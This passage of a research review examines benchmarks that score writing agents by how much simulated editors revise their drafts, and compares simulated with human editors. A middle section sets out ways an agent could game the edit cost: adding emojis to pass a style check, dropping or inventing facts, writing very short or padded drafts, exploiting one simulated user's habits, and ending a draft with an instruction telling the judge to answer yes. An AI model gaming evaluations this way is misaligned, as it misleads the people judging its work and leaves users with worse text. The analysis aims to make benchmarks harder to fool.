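On PRELUDE, the new preference-match score correlates with preference accuracy no more strongly than edit distance does (0.42 compared with -0.43). On emails alone, its correlation is weaker than edit distance's (0.18 compared with -0.26). The judge sees only the agent's text, and the test agents don't learn from revisions, so whether the user edits shouldn't affect the preference-match score. The differences of 0.03 and 0.04 between the first two columns are therefore probably chance. They give a rough idea of the noise, and the difference between 0.42 and 0.43 is too small to be meaningful.

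Removing the editing contributed little to the improvement to 0.73, which appears only when the profiles also change and judged similarity replaces accuracy. For edit distance, removing the editing caused most of the drop in correlation, as the haiku example would suggest. PLUME's correlation of 0.01 is therefore a reason not to use edit distance on independent texts, but it is not direct evidence against PRELUDE.

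The researchers didn't test the remaining combination, in which a user with PLUME's profiles edits the agent's draft. If PRELUDE's overlapping and ordinary profiles are the main problem, edit distance might work considerably better in that setup. A benchmark could also keep the edits and report both scores.

The 0.73 may partly reflect how much text the agent received. In PLUME, the length of the agent's preferences in characters correlates with the preference-match score at 0.71. Each test agent holds part of the true profile, so a longer description is normally more complete. The judge may be scoring little more than the number of entries, which wouldn't help with an agent whose long description is wrong.

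In PLUME, GPT-4o also writes the user's examples and rates both the agent's preferences and its texts. If GPT-4o interprets "old timey radio" in an unusual way, an agent that picks up this interpretation from the examples will get good ratings from a judge that shares it. There is little sign that the judge favors its own writing. When agents received the true profile, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5 7B averaged 1.75 on summaries, slightly above GPT-4o's 1.69. That comparison doesn't cover agents that learn from GPT-4o's examples, where a shared interpretation of a style could matter more.

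PLUME also no longer measures how much work an assistant would save, because its user never corrects the agent's text. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* adds the practical objection that asking people to write summaries from scratch so that an agent can learn from them would probably make the assistant less pleasant to use. A real assistant could instead learn from texts the person has already written, but it would then miss the corrections people make to its drafts.

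### PROSE

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues designed their agent, PROSE, for PLUME. It starts from preferences stored with up to three earlier examples and writes a text. It then compares its text with the user's, revises its description of the user's preferences and writes again, up to five times. For example, if the user's text rhymes and the agent's doesn't, the next description might include rhyme, and the next attempt shows whether this brings the agent's text closer to the user's. PROSE then splits the descriptions into single preferences. The language model rates how well each one matches the user's texts, from -2 to +2, and PROSE drops those with a low average. This removes preferences that fit only one document, such as "include personal details about characters".

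The next table gives averages over four language models and both tasks.

| Agent in PLUME | Judged similarity (0 to 4) | Preference match (-2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.00 | -1.00 |
| CIPHER, $k=5$ | 1.46 | 0.09 |
| CIPHER, $k=1$ | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| PROSE with one step and no verification | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| PROSE | 1.49 | 1.07 |
| Past examples in the prompt | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| PROSE plus past examples | 1.37 | 1.49 |
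| Oracle | 3.87 | 1.83 |

PROSE closed 73% of the gap between the no-learning agent and the oracle, compared with 40% for the better version of CIPHER. Most of this advantage came from the prompts. The one-step version, which works on the same principle as CIPHER but uses PROSE's prompts, closed 61%. When Gao and colleagues prompt the model to explain an edit, they ask for a short phrase and only "widely used" preferences. If the CIPHER agents in PLUME kept this wording, it would have seriously handicapped them with users who want rhyming screenplays.

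In PLUME too, a good text is weak evidence that the agent can describe what the user wants. CIPHER with $k=5$ and PROSE have almost the same judged similarity, 1.46 and 1.49, but their texts differ by nearly one point in preference match. The agent with past examples never describes the user's preferences, so its similarity is zero by definition, yet its texts match those preferences better than PROSE's do. The correlation of 0.73 came from agents that held correct fragments of the profile, and it doesn't carry over well to agents that have to learn the preferences.

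This matters if "learned" means having a description that a user could read and correct, which Gao and colleagues claim as an advantage of CIPHER. If it only means being able to write in the right style, the agent with past examples has learned a great deal.

### PRELUDE again, with a second score

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also ran these agents on PRELUDE. They told every agent the source of each document, so retrieving the wrong kind of example was no longer a problem. They measured edit distance, accuracy and preference match together, so the rerun shows whether the three agree.

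| Agent | Summaries: accuracy | Summaries: edit distance | Summaries: match | Emails: accuracy | Emails: edit distance | Emails: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.20 | 107.8 | -0.74 | 0.25 | 48.1 | 0.86 |
| CIPHER, $k=1$ | 0.61 | 48.0 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 12.1 | 1.04 |
| CIPHER, $k=5$ | 0.46 | 33.9 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 13.3 | 1.09 |
| PROSE | 0.68 | 9.3 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 14.1 | 1.10 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.62 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.57 |

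For summaries, the measures mostly agree. PROSE scores best among the learning agents on all three. It closes 92% of the gap to the oracle in edit distance and 81% in preference match.

In emails, PROSE closed 72% of the gap in edit distance but only 34% in preference match. For CIPHER with $k=1$, the figures are 77% and 25%. A user who accepts drafts that only partly fit the profile would produce this pattern. The costs are noisy (CIPHER's is 12.1, with a standard error of 15), but the earlier rerun in *PREDICT* shows the same pattern for emails, where that paper's agent closed 40% of the gap in edit distance and 11% in preference match.

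On emails, the agent that learned nothing had more than three times PROSE's edit distance, yet its accuracy was 0.25 and PROSE's was 0.01. It always guesses an empty text, which is presumably closest to the same profile every time and therefore right for one of the four kinds of email.

PROSE's score of 0.01 is harder to explain. It would also have scored 0.25 if all its descriptions had been closest to one profile, so they must nearly always have been closer to some other kind's profile than to the right one. The researchers suggest that overlap between the profiles may be the cause. The form of the descriptions could also matter, since PROSE writes long lists of instructions and BERTScore compares them with a few short phrases.

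PROSE's emails matched the true profiles somewhat better than the no-learning agent's did, so the 0.01 probably reflects a weakness in the preference accuracy measure more than in PROSE. This also weakens the case against edit distance, because a correlation of -0.43 with an unreliable measure of knowledge may understate how closely edit distance tracks what an agent knows. However, edit distance has a similar correlation with judged similarity, so this is only a limited defense of PRELUDE.

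A correct guess about the user's preference may also fail to lower the cost. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, an agent that learned from human edits correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly". Its later summaries didn't get shorter, because the note didn't include the length of the original or the edited summary.

### How later studies use the two benchmarks

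*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* uses PLUME's preference-match score on 25 documents from each of the nine sources, but leaves out preference inference, which PLUME was built to test. The researchers also rate coherence separately, because strong steering can make a text incoherent and the preference-match score alone might not show it.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say the preference-match score correlates well with human judgments, but their evidence is indirect. They reported how often people preferred one agent's texts to another's and did not compare the score with human ratings of the same texts.

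Misra and colleagues cite *PREDICT* but keep edit distance as their only score. Their fine-tuned agents never write down a guess at the user's preference, so preference accuracy and judged similarity don't apply. A preference-match score would have worked, since it needs only the text and the true profile. The evidence that these agents learned particular styles is a few sample texts. Two of the four samples from the agent with the lowest summarization cost are in the wrong style.

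## How the cost can be lowered without serving the user

An agent's edit cost can be low because the user likes its drafts, or because the simulated user fails to notice or fix what is wrong with them. The second can happen without anyone intending it, because both the methods and their developers select for low cost regardless of its cause. CIPHER's tolerance rule keeps any guess that led to a light edit, the late ensemble's bandit favors whichever policy has had the lowest cost so far, and a developer who compares versions by total cost will pick the one with the lowest.

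Reinforcement learning on the edit distance would be the method most likely to exploit these weak points, but Misra and colleagues only analyzed it in theory, and Gao and colleagues didn't train their agent's model at all. The evidence for most of the loopholes below therefore comes from either the benchmark's design or experiments with other models trained against simulated users or model judges.

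### Passing the check with surface signs

A single yes from the satisfaction check sets the cost of the whole round to zero, so an agent can lower its cost by doing anything that makes a yes more likely, whether or not it improves the draft. For example, the profile for scientific abstracts is "tweet style, simple English, inquisitive, skillful foreshadowing, with emojis". Adding emojis and hashtags is easier than writing in simple English. If GPT-4 accepts a dense technical summary because it has emojis, the agent incurs no cost and the user gets a post that few people will understand.

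Suppose the user accepts 20% of an agent's summaries and makes 120 edits to each of the others, for an average cost of $0.8 \times 120 = 96$. The agent then adds 10 tokens of emojis and hashtags to each summary, which raises the acceptance rate to 30%. Even if the user deletes all 10 tokens from every rejected summary, the average cost falls to $0.7 \times 130 = 91$.

An agent that doesn't know which profile applies could also hedge by combining features of several. For example, a bulleted list of questions and answers with emojis has an obvious feature of three of the five summarization profiles. Models did something similar in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), which trained them against a small judge model, Qwen2.5 3B. Some put several possible replies in parentheses, and others wrote implausibly long replies or repeated recent turns word for word. The researchers blocked some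 of the simpler tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but new tricks appeared. All the tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) tested how readily models learn such a shortcut by adding a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Over 100 training steps, models that reason before answering and models that don't both learned to exploit the bonus almost fully, though the reasoning models did so sooner. PRELUDE has no deliberately added bonus, but if GPT-4 gives too much weight to emojis, a model trained with reinforcement learning could learn to exploit that in a similar way.

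The program pastes the draft into GPT-4's prompt just before the question about style, so a draft could even end with a claim that it fits the reader's taste perfectly, or with an instruction to answer yes. Gao and colleagues don't report any such case, but *OdysSim* (2026), a project that trains models to simulate human behavior, had to add a language model that detects and penalizes attempts to target the judge.

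The evidence from PRELUDE itself is only indirect. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran the email task, some agents' drafts received far fewer edits but matched the profiles only slightly better. A lenient check would produce this result even if no agent exploited it.

One remedy is to check a draft against each entry in the profile separately and accept it only if it passes every check. A different model could also recheck a sample of the accepted drafts. These changes make adding a few emojis less effective, but "skillful foreshadowing" is no easier to judge on its own, and the second model may accept drafts because of the same surface features as the first.

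### Leaving out or inventing content

A summary of the Puerto Plata article could match the profile's style with three brief, parallel bullet points giving the province's location, its capital and the year the city was founded, 1502. But it would leave out La Isabela, the first European town in the Americas, and the governor's destruction of Puerto Plata in 1605. The summary would match the style equally well if the agent wrote 1602 instead of 1502.

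The satisfaction check covers only style, so GPT-4 may well accept this draft. If it doesn't, the rewrite step can't restore the missing facts without the article. Leaving facts out also lowers the cost of a rejected draft. If restyling each fact takes 15 edits, a draft with eight facts has a cost of 120 and a draft with three has a cost of 45. A person taking notes for later use would be worse off with the three-fact draft.

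The prompts imply that the cost can be lowered without serving the user, but nobody knows how often this happens, because Gao and colleagues didn't measure whether summaries were accurate or complete. Their tests with people wouldn't have revealed it either, because they told human editors to change a text only if it didn't fit the given style and asked other participants to compare texts by how well they satisfied a preference. The preference-match score in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* doesn't measure accuracy or completeness either, since its judge sees the text and a preference but no source document.

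A benchmark could also check each draft against a list of the main facts in the article. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) evaluates chat assistants with similar checklists. They come from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist of about 11 items. A language model judges how many items a response satisfies.

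For a summary, somebody would have to decide which facts belong on the list, and a user who asks for brevity wants some of them left out. Rewarding an agent for every fact it includes can also lead to padding. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques similar to those of human reviewers. They first rewarded recall, the share of the human points that the model also made. The model then made too many points, which raised its reward but worsened its benchmark results, so the researchers switched to a score that also penalized superfluous points. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and the reward for similarity rose while the reward for correct final judgments fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition before comparing the critiques.

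### Writing less

The edit distance is never greater than the length of the longer text, so an agent can limit its cost by writing very little, as long as the revision is also short. Suppose one agent writes a 20-token draft and the user replaces all of it with 30 new tokens, for a cost of 30. Another agent writes a 150-token draft and the user replaces half of its tokens one for one. The second agent's cost is 75, even though the user kept half of its draft and none of the first agent's.

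| | 20-token draft | 150-token draft |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the revision | 30 | 150 |
| Tokens the user keeps | 0 | 75 |
| Edit distance | 30 | 75 |
| Divided by the longer text | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Divided by the draft | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The longer draft gave the user half of a finished summary and the shorter one gave them nothing, yet the longer draft's raw edit distance is two and a half times as high.

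The trick works because GPT-4 has only the 20-token draft to rewrite from, without the article, so it is unlikely to write a full summary. A person who had the article and wanted a 150-token summary would have to add at least 130 tokens to the short draft, which would then have the higher edit cost of the two drafts.

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Misra and colleagues report agents that shortened their drafts to lower the edit cost. *OdysSim* reports a similar problem on one dataset, where the reward counted errors in the model's replies. The replies shrank to phrases like "I'm okay" and "I'm fine", which leave little room for errors. Edit distance also counts things to fix, so an agent trained directly on it might learn to write very short drafts too. *OdysSim* replaced the error count with a rubric and added rewards for matching the length and wording of real people's replies.

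PRELUDE has no human-written summaries to match, but its results could at least include the average length of drafts and revisions, which would reveal an agent that scores well by writing 20-token drafts. Length alone wouldn't show whether the drafts are too short, because 20 tokens may be right for a user who wants quick notes and far too few for one who wants a story.

### Writing more

Dividing the distance by the draft's length, as Misra and colleagues do, removes the advantage of short drafts but creates one for long drafts. Suppose the user changes 40 tokens of a 100-token draft, for a normalized cost of 0.40. If the agent adds 100 tokens of filler and the user leaves it alone, the cost falls to 40/200 = 0.20, even though the user makes the same edits and has twice as much to read. If the user deletes all the filler, the cost rises to 140/200 = 0.70.

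More generally, let $e$ be the number of edits to a draft of $n$ tokens, and let the user delete a share $d$ of $k$ tokens of filler. The filler lowers the cost if

$$\frac{e + dk}{n + k} < \frac{e}{n}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad d < \frac{e}{n}$$

Filler therefore lowers the cost whenever the user deletes a smaller share of it than they change in the rest of the draft. This condition is easier to meet when the rest of the draft is worse. Filler should work less well with profiles that include "brief", because those users are more likely to cut it.

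When the user is likely to reject a draft, an agent can also lower the normalized cost by making the draft longer. If the user replaces a 20-token draft with 80 new tokens, the normalized cost is 4, but it would be only 1 if the rejected draft had 200 tokens.

In Misra and colleagues' experiments, DPO and the early ensemble tended to produce overlong drafts, repeating text up to the length limit whatever the training settings. The researchers cut off each text once it began repeating 200 consecutive characters, and did the same for every other agent to keep the comparison fair.

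This was a failure of the training method. It looks like an exploit of the normalized cost, but neither training objective includes the edit distance, so the agents weren't responding to the cost. The researchers couldn't have caught the failure when they chose the training settings, because they compared settings by the probability each agent assigned to the users' existing revisions, which doesn't require the agent to write anything.

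Trimming repetition from a draft before scoring it can lower the cost a lot. Suppose an agent writes 50 useful words and then repeats itself until the draft reaches 1,000 words, and the user turns this into an 80-word text that keeps 30 of the original words. That takes 970 edits, for a normalized cost of 0.97. If the researchers first trim the draft to 90 words, the same revision takes 60 edits and the normalized cost is 0.67.

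The published costs thus measure the agents together with a filter, and a product would need the same filter to perform as well. Misra and colleagues don't report how many drafts they trimmed or what the costs would have been without trimming, so readers can't tell how much trimming lowered the early ensemble's summarization cost, which was the lowest of any agent.

Future studies could report the raw distance, both normalized distances, and the share of drafts that reach the length limit. Misra and colleagues suggest an explicit length penalty or a more stable training method as alternatives to trimming. A penalty might stop the repetition, but the length-based reward in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* shows that a penalty can also encourage other behavior.

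### Sharing habits with the simulated user

GPT-4 plays both the agent and the user in PRELUDE. If it overuses certain phrases, the agent will write them and the simulated user will probably leave them in, although a person might delete them as tiresome. The edit cost would then be lower than with a human editor even if the agent had learned nothing. Misra and colleagues' results are consistent with this effect, since every agent's cost fell when another Llama model edited the Llama agent's drafts.

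Training can make the problem worse, because the agent can learn the habits of one particular simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) tested this by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent on customer-service tasks against a user played by DeepSeek V3.2. In one run the user's temperature was 0.1, which made its replies predictable, and in another it was 1.0, which made them more varied. The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and learned faster.

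The researchers then had GPT-4.1 play the user. On retail tasks, the agent from the predictable run improved until about step 600 or 700 of training and then got sharply worse. With DeepSeek as the user, its scores stayed high throughout. The agent from the varied run earned lower rewards in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

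This happened even though no judge scored the agents. A program compared the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent earned the full reward only if it had completed the task. The researchers think that the agent learned to phrase its messages in ways that drew extra hints or favorable replies from DeepSeek. Even a strict content check in PRELUDE would therefore not stop an agent from adapting to the habits of one editor.

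*LOGIGEN* tested its agents only with other models, while Suh and colleagues also tested theirs with 283 people. They trained copies of a small chat assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user from one copy to the next. Two language models judged the conversations and supplied the reward.

One copy of the assistant trained with a language model instructed to play a user, as in PRELUDE. Its reward rose during training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 percentage points), which is no better than chance. A second copy trained with a simulated user fine-tuned on real users' messages. People preferred this copy to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time and to the first copy 57.3% of the time (both ±3.8 points).

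The researchers also tried to make the role-playing user more realistic. The next table shows the results on WildBench, where three models not used in training acted as judges.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing after a real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
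| Role-playing with a random persona | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Better role-playing helped, but the role-playing user still did worse than the fine-tuned user. Using a larger model for the role-playing user brought no clear gain, but increasing the fine-tuned user's size from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%.

The choice of simulated user mattered most for tasks like those in PRELUDE. Training with the fine-tuned user instead of the basic role-playing user raised the share of checklist items the assistant satisfied by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 points in editing. In math and coding, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in open-ended tasks depends more on adapting to the user. Their assistants held conversations, though, so the effects may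 differ in size for an agent whose drafts someone edits.

The obvious remedy is to test each agent with several simulated users. Suh and colleagues found that such tests can predict how well an assistant will do with people. Assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse when the fine-tuned model played the user, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned model also did well with role-playing users. Misra and colleagues partly apply this remedy by testing with a second editor, but both of their editors are prompted role-players.

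Adding more role-players helps less if they all differ from people in the same way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on an index of human-like behavior and feedback. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100, while people scored 92.7.

Better prompts may not be enough either. In *AutoSim* (2026), which simulates people using a conversational search system, the default user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The researchers tried instructing the model to be terse, giving it real examples and repeatedly revising the prompt automatically. These changed summary statistics such as message length, but a classifier could still easily distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. Only changing the model's weights closed the gap. Doing this for PRELUDE would require a large collection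 of real people's edits, which simulated users were meant to make unnecessary.

### Moving work out of the edits

The edit cost doesn't include the time a user spends reading, checking facts or answering questions. Suppose one assistant writes an email that needs 60 words of edits. Another asks five questions first, the user answers each in 12 words, and the resulting email needs 8 words of edits. The second assistant's edit cost is 87% lower, but the user typed 68 words instead of 60 and also had to read the questions. Some users might still prefer this, but the score doesn't measure that.

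If a benchmark gave the agent a separate turn for questions, the agent could ask what style the user wants. A simulated user has the whole profile in its prompt and could recite it, so the agent would have little left to learn from edits. Many real users couldn't answer as fully. This problem doesn't arise in PRELUDE, where agents have no such turn.

Models ask more or fewer questions if doing so raises their reward. Superfluous clarifying questions were among the tricks that worked on the small judge in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chat model to write messages that users were likely to mark with a heart, and the trained versions ended their messages with a follow-up question about half as often as the original model.

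A benchmark that lets the model ask questions could count every word the user types, including answers, and separately report how many words the user has to read. Combining the two counts into one score would require weights, such as how many words of reading take as much work as one edit, and simulated users can't provide those weights.

### Reserving some rounds for people

Benchmark designers could also have human editors revise a random sample of the test rounds. If Gao and colleagues had done this with one round in ten, editors would have revised 1,440 drafts, 20 per task for each of the 12 agents in each of the three runs. That would be enough to reveal repetition or badly incomplete summaries, if the editors had the source documents and could fix more than the style, but not to reliably separate agents with similar scores. Even with 283 participants, the margins of error in Suh and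 colleagues' study were about 4 percentage points.

Developers would also have to keep these rounds out of training, because models can exploit real people's feedback too. The heart reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* came from users, who often gave them at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of the model's messages that included "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly optimized version, which sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily. Repeatedly choosing agent versions by their results in the human rounds would also favor this kind of exploitation, though less strongly than training would.

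The researchers added the predicted hearts to a score for helpfulness, so a gain in one could make up for a loss in the other. They suggest instead requiring a high helpfulness score and maximizing hearts only when that requirement is met. A writing benchmark could likewise compare edit costs only among agents whose drafts are accurate and complete enough. This would exclude agents that lower their edit costs by leaving out facts, as long as the content check is hard to fool.

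## Do simulated editors behave like people?

Gao and colleagues had three people edit summaries written by CIPHER and the oracle agent. The total edit distance per person averaged 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle. Each person received a mix of 20 summaries without knowing which agent had written each one. Like the simulated user, they had to leave a summary unchanged if it already fit the given profile.

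If each agent supplied ten of the 20 summaries, people edited far less than GPT-4 did:

| Average edit distance per summary | CIPHER | Oracle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as the user, 200 rounds | 165 | 33 | 5.0 |
| Human editors, ten summaries per agent | 21 | 10 | 2.2 |

If there were 20 summaries per agent instead, the human averages would be half as large. CIPHER's figures may also exaggerate the difference between GPT-4 and people. CIPHER improves with experience, so if its summaries came from late rounds, GPT-4 would have edited them less than the 200-round average suggests. But the oracle doesn't learn, and GPT-4 still changed the oracle's summaries more than three times as much as people did.

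Seven other people, recruited through the researchers' personal network, compared summaries without editing them. Each matchup had 15 pairs from the last 50 rounds, three for each kind of document, and a majority vote decided each pair. CIPHER won 11 of 15 pairs (73.3%) against the edit-examples agent. If the two agents were equally good, CIPHER would still win at least 11 pairs about 6% of the time. The judges preferred the oracle to CIPHER. The paper reports a 23.7% win rate for CIPHER in that matchup, which may be a misprint, since three wins out of 15 would be 20% and four would be 26.7%.

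Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had 16 people, three of them machine-learning researchers, compare texts from PLUME. They preferred PROSE combined with past examples over past examples alone in 69.4% of comparisons, and over CIPHER in 91.8%. (The paper calls the preferred agent "PLUME+ICL", apparently a slip for PROSE, since PLUME is the benchmark.) The language-model judge had ranked the three agents in the same order. The study used 20 pairs per matchup and covered four of the nine profiles.

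The agents in these tests all learned from language models, CIPHER from GPT-4's edits and PROSE from GPT-4o's texts. People saw only the results, so the tests can't show whether the agents would have learned as much from human editors.

### Three standards

How closely a simulated editor has to resemble people depends on what researchers want to conclude from it. There are at least three standards:

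- *Same edits*: given the same draft and profile, the simulated user makes the changes a person would make, about as often. In the earlier notation, $q_{\text{sim}}(y' \mid x, y) \approx q_{\text{human}}(y' \mid x, y)$.
- *Same gain*: an agent that learns lowers its cost by the same proportion, compared with the no-learning agent, whether the editor is simulated or human.
- *Same ranking*: the agents finish in the same order.

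A developer choosing between two agents needs only the same ranking. A company that wants to advertise 30% less editing needs the same gain.

A simulated user can fail the strictest standard and still meet the others. If GPT-4 made exactly three times as many edits as a person to every draft, the proportional gains and the ranking would still be correct, provided the drafts stayed the same. In PRELUDE, however, the agent learns from the edits, so an editor with different habits changes what the agent writes next. Unrealistic edits can therefore distort the gains and the ranking too.

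In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4 and the human editors ranked the two agents the same way but differed on the size of the gap. Knowing the true profile lowered CIPHER's edit-distance cost by 80% with GPT-4 and by 54% with people. The test didn't include the no-learning agent, so it doesn't show how much CIPHER's learning reduced people's editing.

### Letting agents learn from people

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, by Felix Gröner and Erin Chiou, compares the results of agents learning from human editors with those from a simulation. GPT-4o wrote all the drafts. One agent did not learn from edits, one saw the last five drafts with their revisions, and one kept a running list of the user's preferences.

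In the simulation, GPT-4o also played the user. Each of the three agents summarized 20 shortened Wikipedia articles for each of four audiences, three times over, for a total of 720 summaries. After a single edit, both learning agents needed significantly less editing than the no-learning agent. Their scores did not change significantly between round 2 and round 20. For managers, however, the no-learning agent did about as well as the other two, apparently because GPT-4o's default summary is already close to what it edits toward when it plays a manager.

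For the human experiment, Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, 60 through the research platform Prolific and 16 from a pool of undergraduates. Each person worked with one agent on ten summaries, either for young children watching television or for busy managers. Unlike the simulated users, they could read the original article. They were instructed not to spend too long on each summary.

Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 18 who took less than five minutes, too little time to read everything, and another 16 who left the first summary unchanged. That left 30 people, divided unevenly among the agents.

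| Agent | With GPT-4o as the user | With human editors | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | reference for the other two | no significant change from first to last round | 9 |
| Past edits in the prompt | better after one edit, then flat | no significant change | 13 |
| List of preferences | better after one edit, then flat | significant improvement | 8 |

Gröner and Chiou distrust the one improvement because all eight people who worked with the preference-list agent seemed to edit by cutting sentences, with little or no rephrasing. Some of their work showed signs of fatigue. The agent also took longer to load, which may have driven away the more demanding participants and left those content with minimal edits.

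The researchers conclude that the learning agents did not help people enough to justify the extra computation, though they would have concluded the opposite from the simulation alone.

The human experiment is too small to show that the agents can't learn from people. With 13 participants, it would detect an average gain of half a standard deviation only about half the time. The analysis also compares each group's first round with its last and doesn't directly compare the human gain with the simulated one. The agents were simplified versions of earlier ones, and GPT-4o was the only model.

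The exclusions may have removed people who were satisfied with the first summary. Gröner and Chiou assume that this summary always needed editing, since the agent knew nothing about the user yet. That is doubtful for managers, because participants rated the drafts for managers about 22 points more appropriate than those for children on a scale from 0 to 100.

Excluding them also makes an improvement easier to find, because everyone who remained had edited the first draft but could leave the last one alone. When the researchers put the 16 people back, the pattern was the same, and only the preference-list agent improved significantly. (They report $p = .002$ for this result, but their test statistic, $t(14) = 2.24$, corresponds to about .02 in a one-sided test.)

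Of the 46 people who took at least five minutes, 16 were excluded because they left the first summary unchanged. If many people treat an assistant's drafts this way, a realistic simulated user should sometimes leave an unsuitable draft alone, and the agent would learn nothing useful from that round.

### How people and models revise

The revisions themselves also differed, most clearly in the summaries for children:

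| Revised summaries for children | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 157.3 | 87.6 |
| Lexical diversity (different words divided by all words) | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 76.8 | 63.6 |

GPT-4o's revisions were almost twice as long as the human participants' and easier to read. They also differed in lexical diversity, perhaps largely because longer texts repeat more words. The instructions differed slightly too, since only the human participants had to include an open question for the children. The differences were much smaller for managers, though the one in length was still significant.

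One participant had to adapt a four-sentence summary of NotebookLM, Google's note-taking tool, for a children's television segment that was supposed to be exciting and fun. The participant cut the summary to two sentences but kept "AI-driven", "podcast-like format" and the mention of PDFs. From this edit, the preference-list agent inferred that the user wanted a factual tone and no imagery. The inference fit the edit but was very poor guidance for writing a children's show.

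Another participant, also writing for children, did almost the reverse with a summary about Emojli, a social network that allowed only emojis. The participant rewrote the summary as a little story about "a silly and fun app", asked the children a question and added 13 emojis. This was the last round, and the agent still hadn't picked up the style from the participant's earlier edits.

These two people had the same audience description but edited in nearly opposite ways. Gröner and Chiou describe GPT-4o's writing styles as more extreme and more consistent than people's. Exaggerated, consistent edits are easier to learn from, which would explain why one example was enough in the simulation. GPT-4o also doesn't get tired, and when the researchers removed the satisfaction check, it rewrote so heavily that the differences between the agents shrank.

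People other than hurried online participants also seem to edit by cutting. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) finds that people improve scientific abstracts mostly by substituting and pruning text. People may also edit a model's prose less heavily than other people's. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors edited abstracts without knowing who had written them. When an abstract was AI-generated, their edits were about 63 characters smaller on average than when it was human-written, and they were more confident in them.

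PRELUDE's two-step design matches people's tendency to change either almost nothing or a great deal when they edit. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) includes 36 cases in which writers produced a text with a chatbot and then edited it. The writers left the chatbot's draft nearly unchanged in 58% of cases, edited it moderately in 16%, and rewrote much of it in 25%. However, they had exchanged up to 18 messages with the chatbot before editing, so many drafts were probably better than an agent's first attempt in PRELUDE.

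*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human and model revisions more directly. It uses essay drafts from before AI writing assistants were common, each of which the writer had revised after receiving comments from a human expert. Language models were given the same drafts and comments to revise. The models often changed the writer's conclusion, for example by making an essay more neutral or positive about self-driving cars. They also tended to remove colloquial phrases, anecdotes and examples.

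The comparison favors the human writers because they were revising their own essays and knew what they meant to argue, but real users of a writing assistant also know what they mean to say. PRELUDE's simulated user has only a style profile, and nothing in the profile would stop it from changing the argument.

### Does the simulation get the size of the gain right?

Larger studies have compared simulated users with people on customer service tasks, where the user sends messages instead of editing drafts. Most use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes bookings or handles returns for a customer played by a language model. These studies show how replacing people with simulated users affects an agent's score, but they can't show how well a model edits.

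In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most general-purpose models playing the customer made the agent look better than it did with people. These simulated customers gave more information in each message and complained less. They were also more polite and talkative than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people.

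*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made an agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Comparisons between agents would still be sound if simulation raised every agent's score by the same amount, but with this uneven error, an improvement that mainly affects one of these groups of tasks could look larger or smaller than it is. Changing the model that played the customer also changed success rates by up to 9 percentage points, which is as large as many differences between agents.

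The error also varied between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A writing benchmark could have the same problem if its simulated user treats one group's style as the natural way to write.

Gröner and Chiou used GPT-4o and Gao and colleagues used GPT-4, but newer models may not do much better. On the human-likeness index in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, only slightly above GPT-4o's 71.2 and still far below people. More capable GPT models tended to be better simulated users, but the researchers found no reliable trend in other model families. When they rewrote the prompt for GPT-5 mini based on what they had learned about people, some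 habits became more realistic and others less so, and the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Does it get the ranking right?

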